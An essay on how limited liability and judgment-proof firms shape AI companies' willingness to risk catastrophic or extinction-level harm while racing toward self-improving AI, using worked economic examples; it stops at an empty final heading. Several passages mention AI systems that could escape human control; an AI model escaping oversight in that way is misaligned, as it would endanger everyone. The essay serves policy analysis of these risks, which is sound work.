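# Limited Liability and the Judgment-Proof Problem in the Race to Self-Improving AI

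## Limited liability and harms too large to pay for

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested, however much the company owes. It has been standard for corporations in the United States and elsewhere for more than a century, and it protects the owners of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build some of the most capable AI systems. These companies are now working towards AI that can do much of the research needed to improve AI. Some of their leaders think such systems could cause far more harm than any company could pay for, up to human extinction. This raises the question of whether owners whose losses are capped will accept risks that a government would refuse.

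### Why owners can lose only what they put in

In *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) explain limited liability with the example of $100 of stock. The buyer can lose that $100 but nothing more. If the company later poisons a river and owes a billion dollars for the clean-up, the stock may become worthless, but no court will take the shareholder's house. The company itself owes the whole billion and must pay until it has nothing left. The limit also protects lenders. A bank that lent the company $100 may lose the loan, but it does not have to pay for the clean-up.

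The law grants limited liability so that companies can raise money more cheaply and people can trade shares easily. Without it, even one share would put an investor's entire savings at risk, so a prudent investor would buy into very few companies and watch each of them closely. She would also have to watch her fellow shareholders, because creditors would come to her if the others couldn't pay. For the same reason, a share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, so it could have no single market price. With limited liability, she can put a little money into a hundred companies, ignore most of them and sell whenever she likes.

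Easterbrook and Fischel add that limited liability frees managers to try risky but worthwhile projects, such as new products, because a failure will not ruin investors. A company that must spend billions on computing before it knows whether its next AI system will sell is a good example.

Courts occasionally make shareholders pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Easterbrook and Fischel compare it to lightning. Nearly all the cases they discuss involve either subsidiaries of larger companies or companies whose few owners also manage them.

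### Who bears the rest of the loss

Once the owners' losses reach their limit, others bear the rest, and it matters a great deal whether they agreed to. Banks, bondholders, suppliers and employees all chose to deal with the company. A lender who thinks it might fail can charge more interest, restrict its conduct in the loan terms, or buy government bonds instead, so the company pays in advance for being risky.

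A person who lives downwind of a chemical plant made no such bargain. Nobody pays her beforehand for the risk that the plant will blow up, and if it does, she has a claim only on what the company has left, which is often less than its assets suggest. Hansmann and Kraakman note in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that under American bankruptcy law, accident victims are paid after secured lenders (those with a claim on particular assets) and share what remains with the ordinary creditors. If a company has $10 billion in assets and owes $6 billion to secured lenders, the victims and ordinary creditors divide the other $4 billion. Owners who fund a company with borrowed money also have less of their own money to lose.

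Economists call such a cost an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who choose to impose it, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. People internalise a cost when they bear it themselves and therefore count it when deciding. The factory's owners internalise the smoke once they have to pay the laundry bills. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, describes the risk from advanced AI as an externality, because developers and their customers get most of the benefit while most of the risk falls on outsiders who have no choice in the matter.

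Legal scholars disagree about how large an externality limited liability creates. Easterbrook and Fischel think critics exaggerate it, because companies buy insurance. Managers can't spread their careers over many companies the way investors spread their money, so they have reason to insure the company against ruin. The insurer then charges more when the company takes more risk. Hansmann and Kraakman, writing six years later, doubted that the usual defences of limited liability hold for accident victims. Oil spills, toxic materials and mass lawsuits had for the first time raised the prospect of claims larger than the net worth of even very large corporations. Both pairs admitted that there was no data to settle the matter.

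The argument from insurance looks weak for AI, though. Easterbrook and Fischel concede that policies exclude very large losses, and that insurers may offer no cover where many losses would strike together. An AI catastrophe would probably cause losses that are both very large and simultaneous.

### Care, activity and the two rules of liability

Courts use two main rules to decide when someone who causes an accident must pay. Under negligence, people are liable only if they took less care than the law requires, as when a driver hits a cyclist while texting. Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, as when a demolition firm's blast breaks the neighbours' windows. Negligence is much more common. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that the law keeps strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of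 explosives. It is unsettled whether courts would put AI in that class.

The choice between strict liability and negligence matters because people can make accidents rarer either by doing something more safely (care) or by doing it less or not at all (activity). *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) bases its comparison of the two rules on this distinction. For a driver, care is his speed and the state of his brakes, and activity is the number of miles he drives.

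Suppose a driver has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100,000 accident, which is an expected cost of $1,000. New brakes cost $300 and would cut the chance to 0.2%, an expected cost of $200. The brakes are worth buying because they reduce the total expected cost from $1,000 to $500. The driver would buy them under strict liability to save $800 in expected damages, and under negligence to avoid being found careless.

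Now suppose that driving is worth only $400 a year to him. Under strict liability, driving would cost him the full $500, so he takes the bus. Under negligence, he pays only for the brakes, so he drives, and pedestrians bear the remaining $200 of risk.

In Shavell's notation, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* is the harm from an accident. The social goal is to minimize *x* + *p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the person who causes the risk bears that whole sum. Under negligence, he bears only *x* if he takes enough care, so he engages in the activity too much, and the excess grows with the remaining expected harm *p(x)h*.

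For an AI company, care means testing, security and monitoring, and activity means whether and how soon it trains the next system. Under negligence, a company that had taken every precaution a court could require would owe nothing for the remaining risk, so its owners would have no financial reason to consider whether to build the system.

Strict liability cures this only if the person responsible can pay. A driver with $5,000 has little reason to fear a $100,000 judgment more than a $5,000 one, an effect Shavell modeled in the 1980s. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls such a person or company judgment-proof, the lawyers' term for being unable to pay in full the damages a court could award. As Easterbrook and Fischel stress, the problem would exist without limited liability, because people can go bankrupt too. Limited liability lowers the point at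 which the problem starts, from everything the owners have to the assets held in the company.

### Three sizes of harm

It helps to sort harms by who could pay for them.

Ordinary accident law can handle company-sized harm, meaning harm that the company responsible can pay for in full. For example, if an AI agent wipes a customer's records, the customer can sue and the company can pay the damages.

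Nation-sized harm exceeds what the company is worth but not what a nation can pay. For scale, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He doubts that any AI company could cover a disaster on that scale by itself. A government can, at least partly, by taxing and borrowing, and the victims bear whatever losses it does not cover. Once the company's value is gone, its owners lose nothing more, so harm of two hundred times the company's worth costs them no more than harm of twice its worth.

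Extinction-level harm, a term that also covers a collapse so complete that no court or treasury survives, leaves nobody to pay or collect damages. In a 2023 survey cited by Friedman, the median respondent among more than 2,500 AI experts gave a 5% probability that AI causes an extinction-level event. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the risk at between 10% and 25%. Since no court could act after such an event, any influence the law has on it must come beforehand.

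Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the harm would be so large that no court could in practice enforce a compensation award. This includes extinction-level harm and much nation-scale harm. He also points to near misses, incidents that do harm small enough to compensate but could easily have become catastrophes, such as an AI-designed virus that infects a dozen people and then dies out.

### The self-improvement threshold

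People would run risks of this size largely because AI is starting to change AI research. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. Researchers would call the loop recursive self-improvement if it ran without human help. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company has not reached that point.

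The self-improvement threshold, the point at which AI systems do enough AI research to markedly speed up the development of their successors, comes earlier. Anthropic's safety policy defines a similar threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly caused by AI doing AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks it already has.

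Her view rests on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and gives a range for the pace of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is sceptical of forecasts based on benchmarks, and calculates that one popular extrapolation overstates the length of research task that AI can handle by 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

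A lead at the threshold could be worth far more than the same lead before it. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and crossing the threshold doubles the pace of progress. During the three months its rival needs to get there, the leader makes what used to be six months of progress. If more capable systems then speed up the work further, the gap in ability keeps widening, even though the rival is never more than three months behind on the calendar. Cotra treats this compounding as a reasonable default expectation. She also says it is slowed because researchers make the easy discoveries first, so AI's help has to keep growing just to keep up the faster pace. The example also assumes that the rival cannot catch up by copying, which may well be false.

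A company that won the race would gain what Friedman calls first-mover advantages, including a disproportionate share of the market and easier access to capital. He adds that the winner might also gain dominant geopolitical leverage, which is what would interest a state. AISI expects that automating AI research could bring forward the capabilities attackers need for cyber or biological attacks. A government that might have these capabilities a year before its rivals, or feared that its rivals would have them first, could come to think almost any sacrifice justified.

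### Companies, governments and the cap on losses

People disagree about whether limited liability makes companies racing to build self-improving AI accept more catastrophic risk than governments would. Those who think it does argue that owners keep the gains, however large, and lose at most the company, so they will go ahead in cases where someone who had to bear the whole loss would stop.

One reply is that an AI that killed everyone would kill the shareholders too, so limited liability would not protect them. If companies are reckless about extinction, their recklessness must then have another cause, such as overconfidence or the race itself. This reply is much weaker for nation-sized harm, which most shareholders would survive.

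Another reply accepts the whole argument about companies but denies that states are any better. Weil notes that the law shields many governments from liability by default, and that officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. A treasury may be able to pay for a national disaster, but the official who approves the risk does not pay personally, and she may be more afraid that a rival state will build self-improving AI first.

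## The case that limited liability makes AI companies take more risk

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how people behave when they could do more harm than they can pay for. One of his examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant. An accident might do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility can't lose more than its $100 million. So, without any malice or miscalculation, it may build a plant that it would never build if it had to pay for all the damage, and it may then spend too little on safety.

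People who think that limited liability makes AI companies reckless apply the same argument to much larger sums.

### What a company does when it can't pay for the harm

A company that would have to pay for all the harm it caused does best by minimizing *x* + *p(x)h*, its spending on care plus the expected harm.

Let *A* be the most the company can lose. If *A* is smaller than *h*, the company minimizes *x* + *p(x)A* instead, because no court can collect more than *A* from it. Limited liability keeps *A* lower by protecting the owners' other property.

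The company keeps spending on care until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. In *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, Miceli and Segerson (2002) write this condition as 1 + *p′(x)A* = 0, where *A* is the company's assets and *p′(x)* is the change in the probability of an accident from one more dollar of care, which is negative because care makes accidents rarer. If the company can pay for the full harm *h*, then *h* replaces *A* and the company spends more on care.

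Shavell's first proposition is that, under strict liability, a company with few enough assets takes no care, because even the first dollar spent on care would reduce its expected liability by less than a dollar. Above that level of assets, its care rises with its assets.

### An example with $1,000 billion of harm

Suppose an AI company is about to train a system that could do $1,000 billion of harm. If the company takes no care, the chance of that harm is 2%. Spending on care lowers the chance, but each billion helps less than the one before. The chance is *p(x)* = 0.02·e^(−*x*/5), where *x* is spending on care in billions of dollars. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

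A party with *A* billion dollars at stake minimizes *x* + 0.02·e^(−*x*/5)·*A*. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(*x*/5) = 0.004·*A*, so the best amount to spend is *x* = 5·ln(0.004·*A*). When *A* is below 250, the formula gives a negative number, so the party spends nothing.

| Most the party can lose | Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the party | Expected cost to everyone |
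|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | $6.9 billion | 0.5% | $11.9 billion | $11.9 billion |
| $500 billion | $3.5 billion | 1% | $8.5 billion | $13.5 billion |
| $250 billion | nothing | 2% | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| $100 billion | nothing | 2% | $2 billion | $20 billion |

The expected costs are the spending on care plus the average loss from a disaster. The party counts only the part of that loss it would bear.

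Even a company with $250 billion to lose may spend nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Its first $1 billion of spending on safety would lower the chance of disaster from 2% to about 1.64%. That reduction is worth $3.6 billion to the public but only $0.9 billion to the company, so the company doesn't spend the money.

The cap on losses can also lead a company to build a system it would otherwise drop. Suppose the system would earn $10 billion. Even with the best possible care, the expected cost to everyone is $11.9 billion, so a company that had to pay for all the harm would not build it. The company with $500 billion at stake expects to bear only $8.5 billion of the cost, so it goes ahead, and the expected cost to everyone is $13.5 billion. The company with $250 billion at stake also goes ahead, and the expected cost to everyone is $20 billion.

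### Negligence helps with care

Strict liability discourages dangerous activities better than negligence does, as long as the person responsible can pay for the harm. When they can't, Shavell finds that negligence is better at getting them to take care. A company that takes the care the law requires owes nothing under negligence, however bad the accident. This rewards care much more than strict liability does, where more care only makes a payout less likely.

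Suppose a court would require the full $6.9 billion of care. The company with $500 billion at stake can spend that and avoid damages, or it can spend $3.5 billion, be negligent, and face another $5 billion in expected damages, so it takes full care. So does any company with more than about $368 billion at stake, even though that is little more than a third of the possible harm. Below that figure, negligence is cheaper, and the company takes as little care as it would under strict liability.

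Negligence liability still doesn't stop the company from building a system that isn't worth building. Once the company has spent its $6.9 billion, it goes ahead with the $10 billion system.

The advantage also depends on courts knowing what proper care is. Weil (2024) points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence would require AI developers only to adopt well-established safety practices, and that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably safe at every level of capability. If the court's standard is well below $6.9 billion, companies will spend only enough to meet it.

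### When care costs money

To keep his model simple, Shavell treated care as effort, like a driver's attention, which doesn't reduce a person's savings. An AI company mostly pays for care with money, and victims can't collect money it has already spent on testing. Miceli and Segerson, following the economist Randolph Beard, show that this makes care a little cheaper for a company that can't pay victims in full. If an accident happens, the victims would have taken that money anyway, so spending it on care leaves the company worse off only when there is no accident. In some cases this effect is large enough that the company spends too much on care.

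The discount is tiny for rare disasters, at most two cents on the dollar when the chance of disaster is 2%. In the example, it would lead the company with $250 billion at stake to spend about $100 million on care instead of nothing, and it would barely change what the $500 billion company spends. So this complication matters for a small firm with frequent accidents, but I doubt anyone should rely on it for an AI catastrophe.

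### Why such a company doesn't want insurance

Easterbrook and Fischel hoped that companies would buy insurance and that insurers would charge the reckless ones more. Shavell's model gives a reason to expect that companies that could do far more harm than they can pay for won't buy insurance.

In another of Shavell's examples, a man has $30,000 and could be liable for $100,000. If he buys full insurance at a fair price, seven-tenths of his premium covers the $70,000 that he would not have had to pay if he were uninsured. That part of the premium protects his victims rather than him.

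The AI company with $500 billion at stake has the same problem. If an insurer could watch its precautions and charge accordingly, and the company bought full cover, it would spend $6.9 billion on full care and pay a premium of $5 billion, which is 0.5% of $1,000 billion. The total is $11.9 billion, compared with $8.5 billion if it stays uninsured, so a company that cares only about its average result will not insure.

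A more risk-averse company might pay extra to avoid ruin. Shavell finds that risk-averse people buy insurance if their assets exceed a critical level and buy none if they don't. So the managers' fear of ruin, on which Easterbrook and Fischel relied, has the least effect on companies that could pay for only a small part of the harm.

### Why owners like wide gambles

Financial economists reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s by thinking about debt. In 1974 Robert Merton valued company debt by treating shares as a kind of option. Two years later Michael Jensen and William Meckling used the idea to help explain why lenders put so many restrictions on borrowers.

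A call option is the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a fixed price. The holder profits if the thing becomes worth more than that price, and can let the option expire if it doesn't. Shareholders in an indebted company have much the same choice. If the company is worth more than it owes, they can pay the lenders and keep the rest. If it's worth less, limited liability means they don't have to pay the difference.

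Options are worth more when the outcome is more uncertain, because the holder gains from good surprises and escapes most of the loss from bad ones. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and owes $80 billion, so its shares are worth $20 billion. Its managers consider a gamble that is equally likely to leave the company worth $160 billion or $20 billion. On average, the gamble reduces the company's value by $10 billion. But the shareholders would end up with either $80 billion or nothing, an average of $40 billion, which doubles the value of their shares at the lenders' expense.

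The temptation to gamble is strongest when a company is close to failing. If the company is worth $70 billion and owes $80 billion, its owners would get nothing by closing it today. A gamble with one chance in ten of raising its value to $130 billion, and nine chances in ten of lowering it to $40 billion, would destroy $21 billion on average. But it is the only option here that might leave the owners with anything. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

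Lenders can guard against this in the loan terms, but the people an AI accident might hurt can't. Their claim still works a lot like a loan, because it falls due after an accident and the owners don't have to pay whatever the company can't. An AI company's shares would therefore behave like an option even if the company had no debt, as long as it could cause more damage than it is worth.

For example, suppose a cautious plan would leave a company worth $300 billion for certain. A faster plan has a 95% chance of leaving it worth $340 billion and a 5% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm. If the harm occurs, the victims receive the company's $300 billion and bear the other $700 billion themselves. The faster plan is worth $323 billion to the owners on average, a gain of $23 billion, but it costs the victims an average of $35 billion. In Shavell's model, the company chooses how likely a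 particular accident is. Under the option argument, owners may also prefer the plan with the widest spread of outcomes, and racing to the self-improvement threshold has about as wide a spread as any plan a company could choose.

### Applying the argument to AI companies

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman applies Shavell's point to AI companies. In practice, a company's liability stops at what it can pay, so it has no financial reason to add precautions against harm beyond that amount. He thinks the race makes this worse, because a company that moves computing power and money from capabilities to safety may fall behind rivals that don't. He would make the other AI companies pay whatever the company that caused the harm can't.

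Weil argues that ordinary damages can't make companies take uninsurable risks into account, so the law has to find another way to charge them for creating those risks.

A defender of the companies could answer that AI also benefits people who don't pay for it, so perhaps companies build too little and some leniency about harm corrects for that. In the example, if the $10 billion system also brought $5 billion of benefits to outsiders, it would be worth building after all. Weil replies that governments can pay directly for the kinds of AI that produce such benefits, and that letting companies off for harm is a badly aimed subsidy. I think he's right, because the company with $500 billion at stake would now be correct to build the system but would still spend only half of what it should on care.

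There are also economic models of AI without courts. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose industries can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some industries can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one, so the best policy is to switch a few industries at first and speed up later. Past an early stage, the best policy is to switch industries more slowly if the new technology improves faster, because in the model a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

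Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies can switch too quickly when they count only part of the damage. Limited liability is one reason a company might do this, but anything else that pushes harm onto outsiders would have the same effect in the model. So their result supports the general worry about externalities, but it is little evidence of how much of the problem company law creates.

Some of the problem may come from developers' beliefs rather than from limited liability. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers are more optimistic about the harm from AI than the rest of society. They find that charging developers for harm then fails to produce the right amount of testing, since the regulator can't observe what developers believe. A developer who thinks a disaster very unlikely won't worry much about having to pay for it. An earlier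 version of the paper also stressed limited liability as an obstacle to such charges, but the main result of the 2026 version depends on the difference in beliefs, which would remain even if shareholders were fully liable.

### Would a government be more careful?

Friedman and Weil argue that companies count too little of the harm, but they don't claim that a government would count more. That claim also requires a government to bear roughly the same losses as the nation. After a disaster, a government pays for relief, loses tax revenue and faces the survivors at the next election. If that puts its stake at the full $1,000 billion, then under the formula it would spend $6.9 billion on care and refuse to build the $10 billion system.

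The economic models give this limited support. Acemoglu and Lensman compare companies with a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who adds up everyone's gains and losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build artificial general intelligence, also uses a planner as its benchmark. Its planner faces no competitive pressure and deploys the technology only when the expected gain to everyone outweighs the risk of ruin.

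A real government has rivals, and its officials have their own careers. If those in charge gave weight to only a quarter of the national loss, they would spend nothing on care, just like the company with $250 billion at stake. The inference about governments therefore depends on officials giving weight to most of the national loss, and Shavell's model can't show whether they do.

### Trout's objection

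Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that inability to pay explains much about how AI companies behave. Trout had earlier treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem, and calls the new conclusion a surprise. That conclusion is based partly on a finding that the largest companies could absorb a $20 billion claim, but Trout also objects to the judgment-proof model itself.

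The objection is that Shavell's model assumes a company cares only about the money and property it has now. Trout notes that this leaves out future profits, privileges a company might lose by declaring bankruptcy, and things other than money. For an AI company, these could easily matter more than its present assets. A young company may own little besides its code and some computers, while its owners expect enormous profits later. Bankruptcy would take those profits from them by closing the company or handing it to creditors. The founders would also lose control of something they have spent years building, and they may not want to hurt anyone.

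Trout does not think Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. Trout takes this to show that something besides inability to pay affects how much risk they take.

I agree about Altman and Musk, but the test doesn't separate the two explanations, because Shavell's model gives the same answer. In the example, a company with $100 billion at stake spends nothing on care, and it would still spend nothing with another $80 billion at stake, because $180 billion is below the $250 billion threshold. Adding $20 billion to the stake of the company with $500 billion would raise its spending by only about $0.2 billion. When the possible harm is $1,000 billion, $20 billion is too little to show whether the cap on losses matters. The thought experiment is a better argument against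 small insurance requirements than against Shavell's model.

The point about future profits is stronger. They belong in *A* because they are part of what a company can lose. A company with $50 billion of property and expected profits worth $450 billion has $500 billion at stake, and it will take more care than its property alone would suggest.

But future profits are finite too, so the company's possible loss is still capped. Suppose the possible harm is $10,000 billion, which is less than the estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Full care would cost $18.4 billion and leave a 0.05% chance of disaster. A company with $1,000 billion at stake, including all its future profits, would spend only $6.9 billion and leave a 0.5% chance, ten times as much. Future profits therefore raise the cap, but the company still takes too little care when the possible harm exceeds it.

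### What a race does to future profits

The prospect of future profits can also make a company less careful. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which owners want their company to survive so that they can collect its later profits. If lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, the company takes more care than Shavell would predict, and perhaps too much. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes even less care than Shavell would predict, because care costs money it needs to survive. Trout puts many AI startups in this second position because they lose a great deal of money and their investors may leave if they fall behind.

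A race makes the reward for hurrying much larger. Suppose the winner will collect $400 billion in profits, and three months of extra tests would lower a company's chance of winning from 50% to 40%. The tests would cost the company $40 billion in expected profits. If they cut the chance of a $1,000 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, they would reduce the public's expected losses by $10 billion. A company with $500 billion at stake would reduce its own expected losses by only $5 billion, so it would skip the tests.

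In this case, though, a company would skip the tests even if it had to pay for the whole disaster, because testing would save it $10 billion, which is still much less than $40 billion. This supports Trout's view that the race for market share distorts AI companies' decisions more than their inability to pay does.

The cap on liability changes a company's decision when the disaster is larger. If the harm would be $10,000 billion, the tests would save a fully liable company $100 billion, so it would run them. The company with $500 billion at stake would still save only $5 billion, so it would skip them. The case against limited liability is therefore strongest when the harm would be many times what a company is worth. For smaller disasters, the race is also a cause, and sometimes the main one.

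The non-financial motives on Trout's list don't reliably make companies careful either. Friedman quotes Musk as saying that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make the killer robots of the *Terminator* films real. Then Musk decided that it would happen with or without him, and now it's "pedal to the metal on humanoid robots and digital superintelligence." In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the people with the strongest incentive to race are those who worry most about extinction and have the least faith in their rivals' safety measures.

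## The case that limited liability does not matter if everyone could die

There is a good argument that limited liability makes no difference to a company's decisions when the possible harm is human extinction. This may seem surprising, because limited liability distorts decisions most when the possible harm is many times what the company is worth, and no harm is larger than extinction.

### What an owner keeps

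Limited liability is valuable to an owner because it protects her other wealth after a disaster. Suppose a founder has $30 billion in an AI company and $5 billion elsewhere, and one of the company's systems does $1,000 billion of damage. She loses her $30 billion stake, but the victims can't claim the $5 billion or her future earnings. If the system kills everyone instead, she loses those too, along with her own life and her children's.

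Suppose the law made owners pay all their companies' debts. The victims of the $1,000 billion accident could then take the founder's other $5 billion. But as Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, "There is no one to bring a lawsuit over human extinction." There would also be no court to hear the case and no founder to pay. The founder can expect to pay nothing for extinction whether or not the law limits her liability, so abolishing the limit gives her no new reason to avoid it.

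The owner's decision can still be terrible for everyone else, because she counts only her own death out of about eight billion. This externality is far larger than the one limited liability creates, but it would exist even if she owned the system personally, without a company.

### One life against eight billion

American government agencies use a figure called the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. It measures what people would pay to avoid small risks of death, not the price at which anyone would sell their life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that rate, a 1% chance of death is as bad for a person as losing $100,000.

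| Whose deaths count | Cost of a 1% chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| One owner | $100,000 |
| The owner and 50 friends and relatives | $5.1 million |
| Everyone in the United States | $34 trillion |
| Everyone in the world | $800 trillion |

The last figure is about seven times what the world economy produces in a year. The $10 million comes from how fairly rich people treat small risks. Most people in the world could not pay nearly that much, but the gap would still be enormous at a tenth of that value. The economist Charles Jones has used this kind of arithmetic to estimate what a country should spend on reducing the risk.

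Suppose a faster plan carries a 1% chance of extinction. An investor who would make $1,000 from it should oppose it if she values her life at $10 million, since the risk to her life is then as bad for her as losing $100,000. A founder who would make $1 billion might go ahead. On purely selfish grounds, she would refuse only if she valued her life at more than $100 billion. That valuation isn't absurd for someone who already has $35 billion, because another billion would hardly change how she lives.

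A little concern for other people could also deter the founder. If she valued each stranger's life at just $12.50, the 1% chance would add $1 billion to her expected loss, and the plan would no longer be worth it to her.

### Why someone who dreads extinction may still risk it

Katja Grace argues in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) that a person can care a great deal about humanity's survival and still risk it. She imagines someone deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet. He believes that some model will eventually threaten humanity, but he sees only a 1% chance that it's this one. He values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as his own career.

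If he did value it at ten careers, a 1% chance of losing it would be an expected loss of a tenth of a career. Cancelling the project would be a bigger loss to him, so he would deploy the model. If a hundred people in a row made the same choice at the same odds, the chance of extinction would be 63%.

This example doesn't require anyone to own shares. The man's calculation would be the same if he worked for a salary at a university or a government laboratory. It does depend on his giving strangers very little weight, but Grace points out that most of us do the same when we keep money that would help someone poorer far more.

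She adds that the expected loss looks even smaller to someone who thinks others will go ahead anyway. If cancelling the project would only cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, he would be sacrificing his career to avoid an expected loss worth a hundredth of it. This reasoning can cancel most of the fear of shared ruin among rivals.

### What the people building AI have said

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three have continued to build more capable systems. Compton and Lachter (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* that Altman and Amodei told world leaders in September 2026 that AI could outpace humanity's ability to control it.

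Amodei told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well, but that there was "maybe 10% or 20%" risk that they wouldn't. He later gave a 25% chance that they would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well," according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Sundar Pichai of Google has called the underlying risk "pretty high" but said he is optimistic. Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. After his company released Grok 4, he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be "alive to see it happen."

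If Amodei's 25% were his chance of dying, he would face a higher risk than in one round of Russian roulette. Limited liability caps only financial losses, so it can't explain why anyone would accept that risk to their own life.

But these numbers also cover catastrophes short of extinction. Trout cites Amodei's 10% to 25% as the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, and some catastrophes of that size would leave survivors, courts and shareholders. The people giving these estimates may also not be candid. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that executives soften their fears in public. The investor David Sacks suspects the opposite, that Anthropic uses safety fears for political advantage.

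Investors were also warned. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company then sold $81.3 billion of shares, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). This doesn't show that the buyers are indifferent to dying, because one person's purchase barely changes the odds of extinction, so even an investor who is terrified of it has little selfish reason to stay away.

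### Explanations that don't involve company law

Optimism about the benefits could explain much of the willingness to take the risk. Amodei told Fortune (2025) that his father's death drives his urgency about beneficial AI. If AI cured most diseases, it could add years to the lives of the people who took the risk of building it. Someone who expects to live another 40 years would break even on a 25% risk of immediate death if success added a little over 13 years. That argument supports building AI eventually much better than it supports hurrying, because they would lose far less than 13 years of life by waiting three years for better safeguards.

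Some founders may also believe they are safer than whoever would take their place. Trout describes a kind of optimism in which people judge the average risk correctly but believe their own risk is lower. An AI founder with this bias could sincerely fear everyone else's AI while believing their own is less dangerous.

Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers," according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei has called it an "outrageous lie" that he thinks only he can build AI safely, but a much weaker belief would be enough reason to start an AI company. If the chance of extinction were 10% without a more careful company in the race and 9% with one, starting that company would save 80 million lives on average, so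 an entirely unselfish person might do it.

The calculation fails if joining the race makes every company move faster. The statement in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. If the extra competition added two percentage points to the risk and the company's care removed only one, its founders would have made extinction more likely, perhaps without ever knowing it.

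Even if no one is biased or selfish, the wrong people may make the decision. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine *N* people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each person estimates the action's true value to the world, *V*, with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

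Suppose *V* is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would act by mistake 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. This is the unilateralist's curse. Everyone in the model wants what is best for the world, but the person who most overestimates the action's value determines whether it happens.

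AI development fits the model fairly well, because a single company could build a system that escapes control. People who think the danger is too great don't start AI companies, or they resign, as Coxon did. Those who remain would be more optimistic than average even if every owner had unlimited liability.

The curse is probably weaker for AI than the formula suggests. The leaders of AI companies read much of the same research and hire from one another, so ten companies may represent only two or three independent judgments. People who know about the curse can also demand more evidence before acting. In one version of the model, the best rule is to act only if the estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two people, or 1 when there are four.

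Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer more to the group, though they concede that history doesn't clearly support the advice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the advice on those grounds.

### Where limited liability still matters

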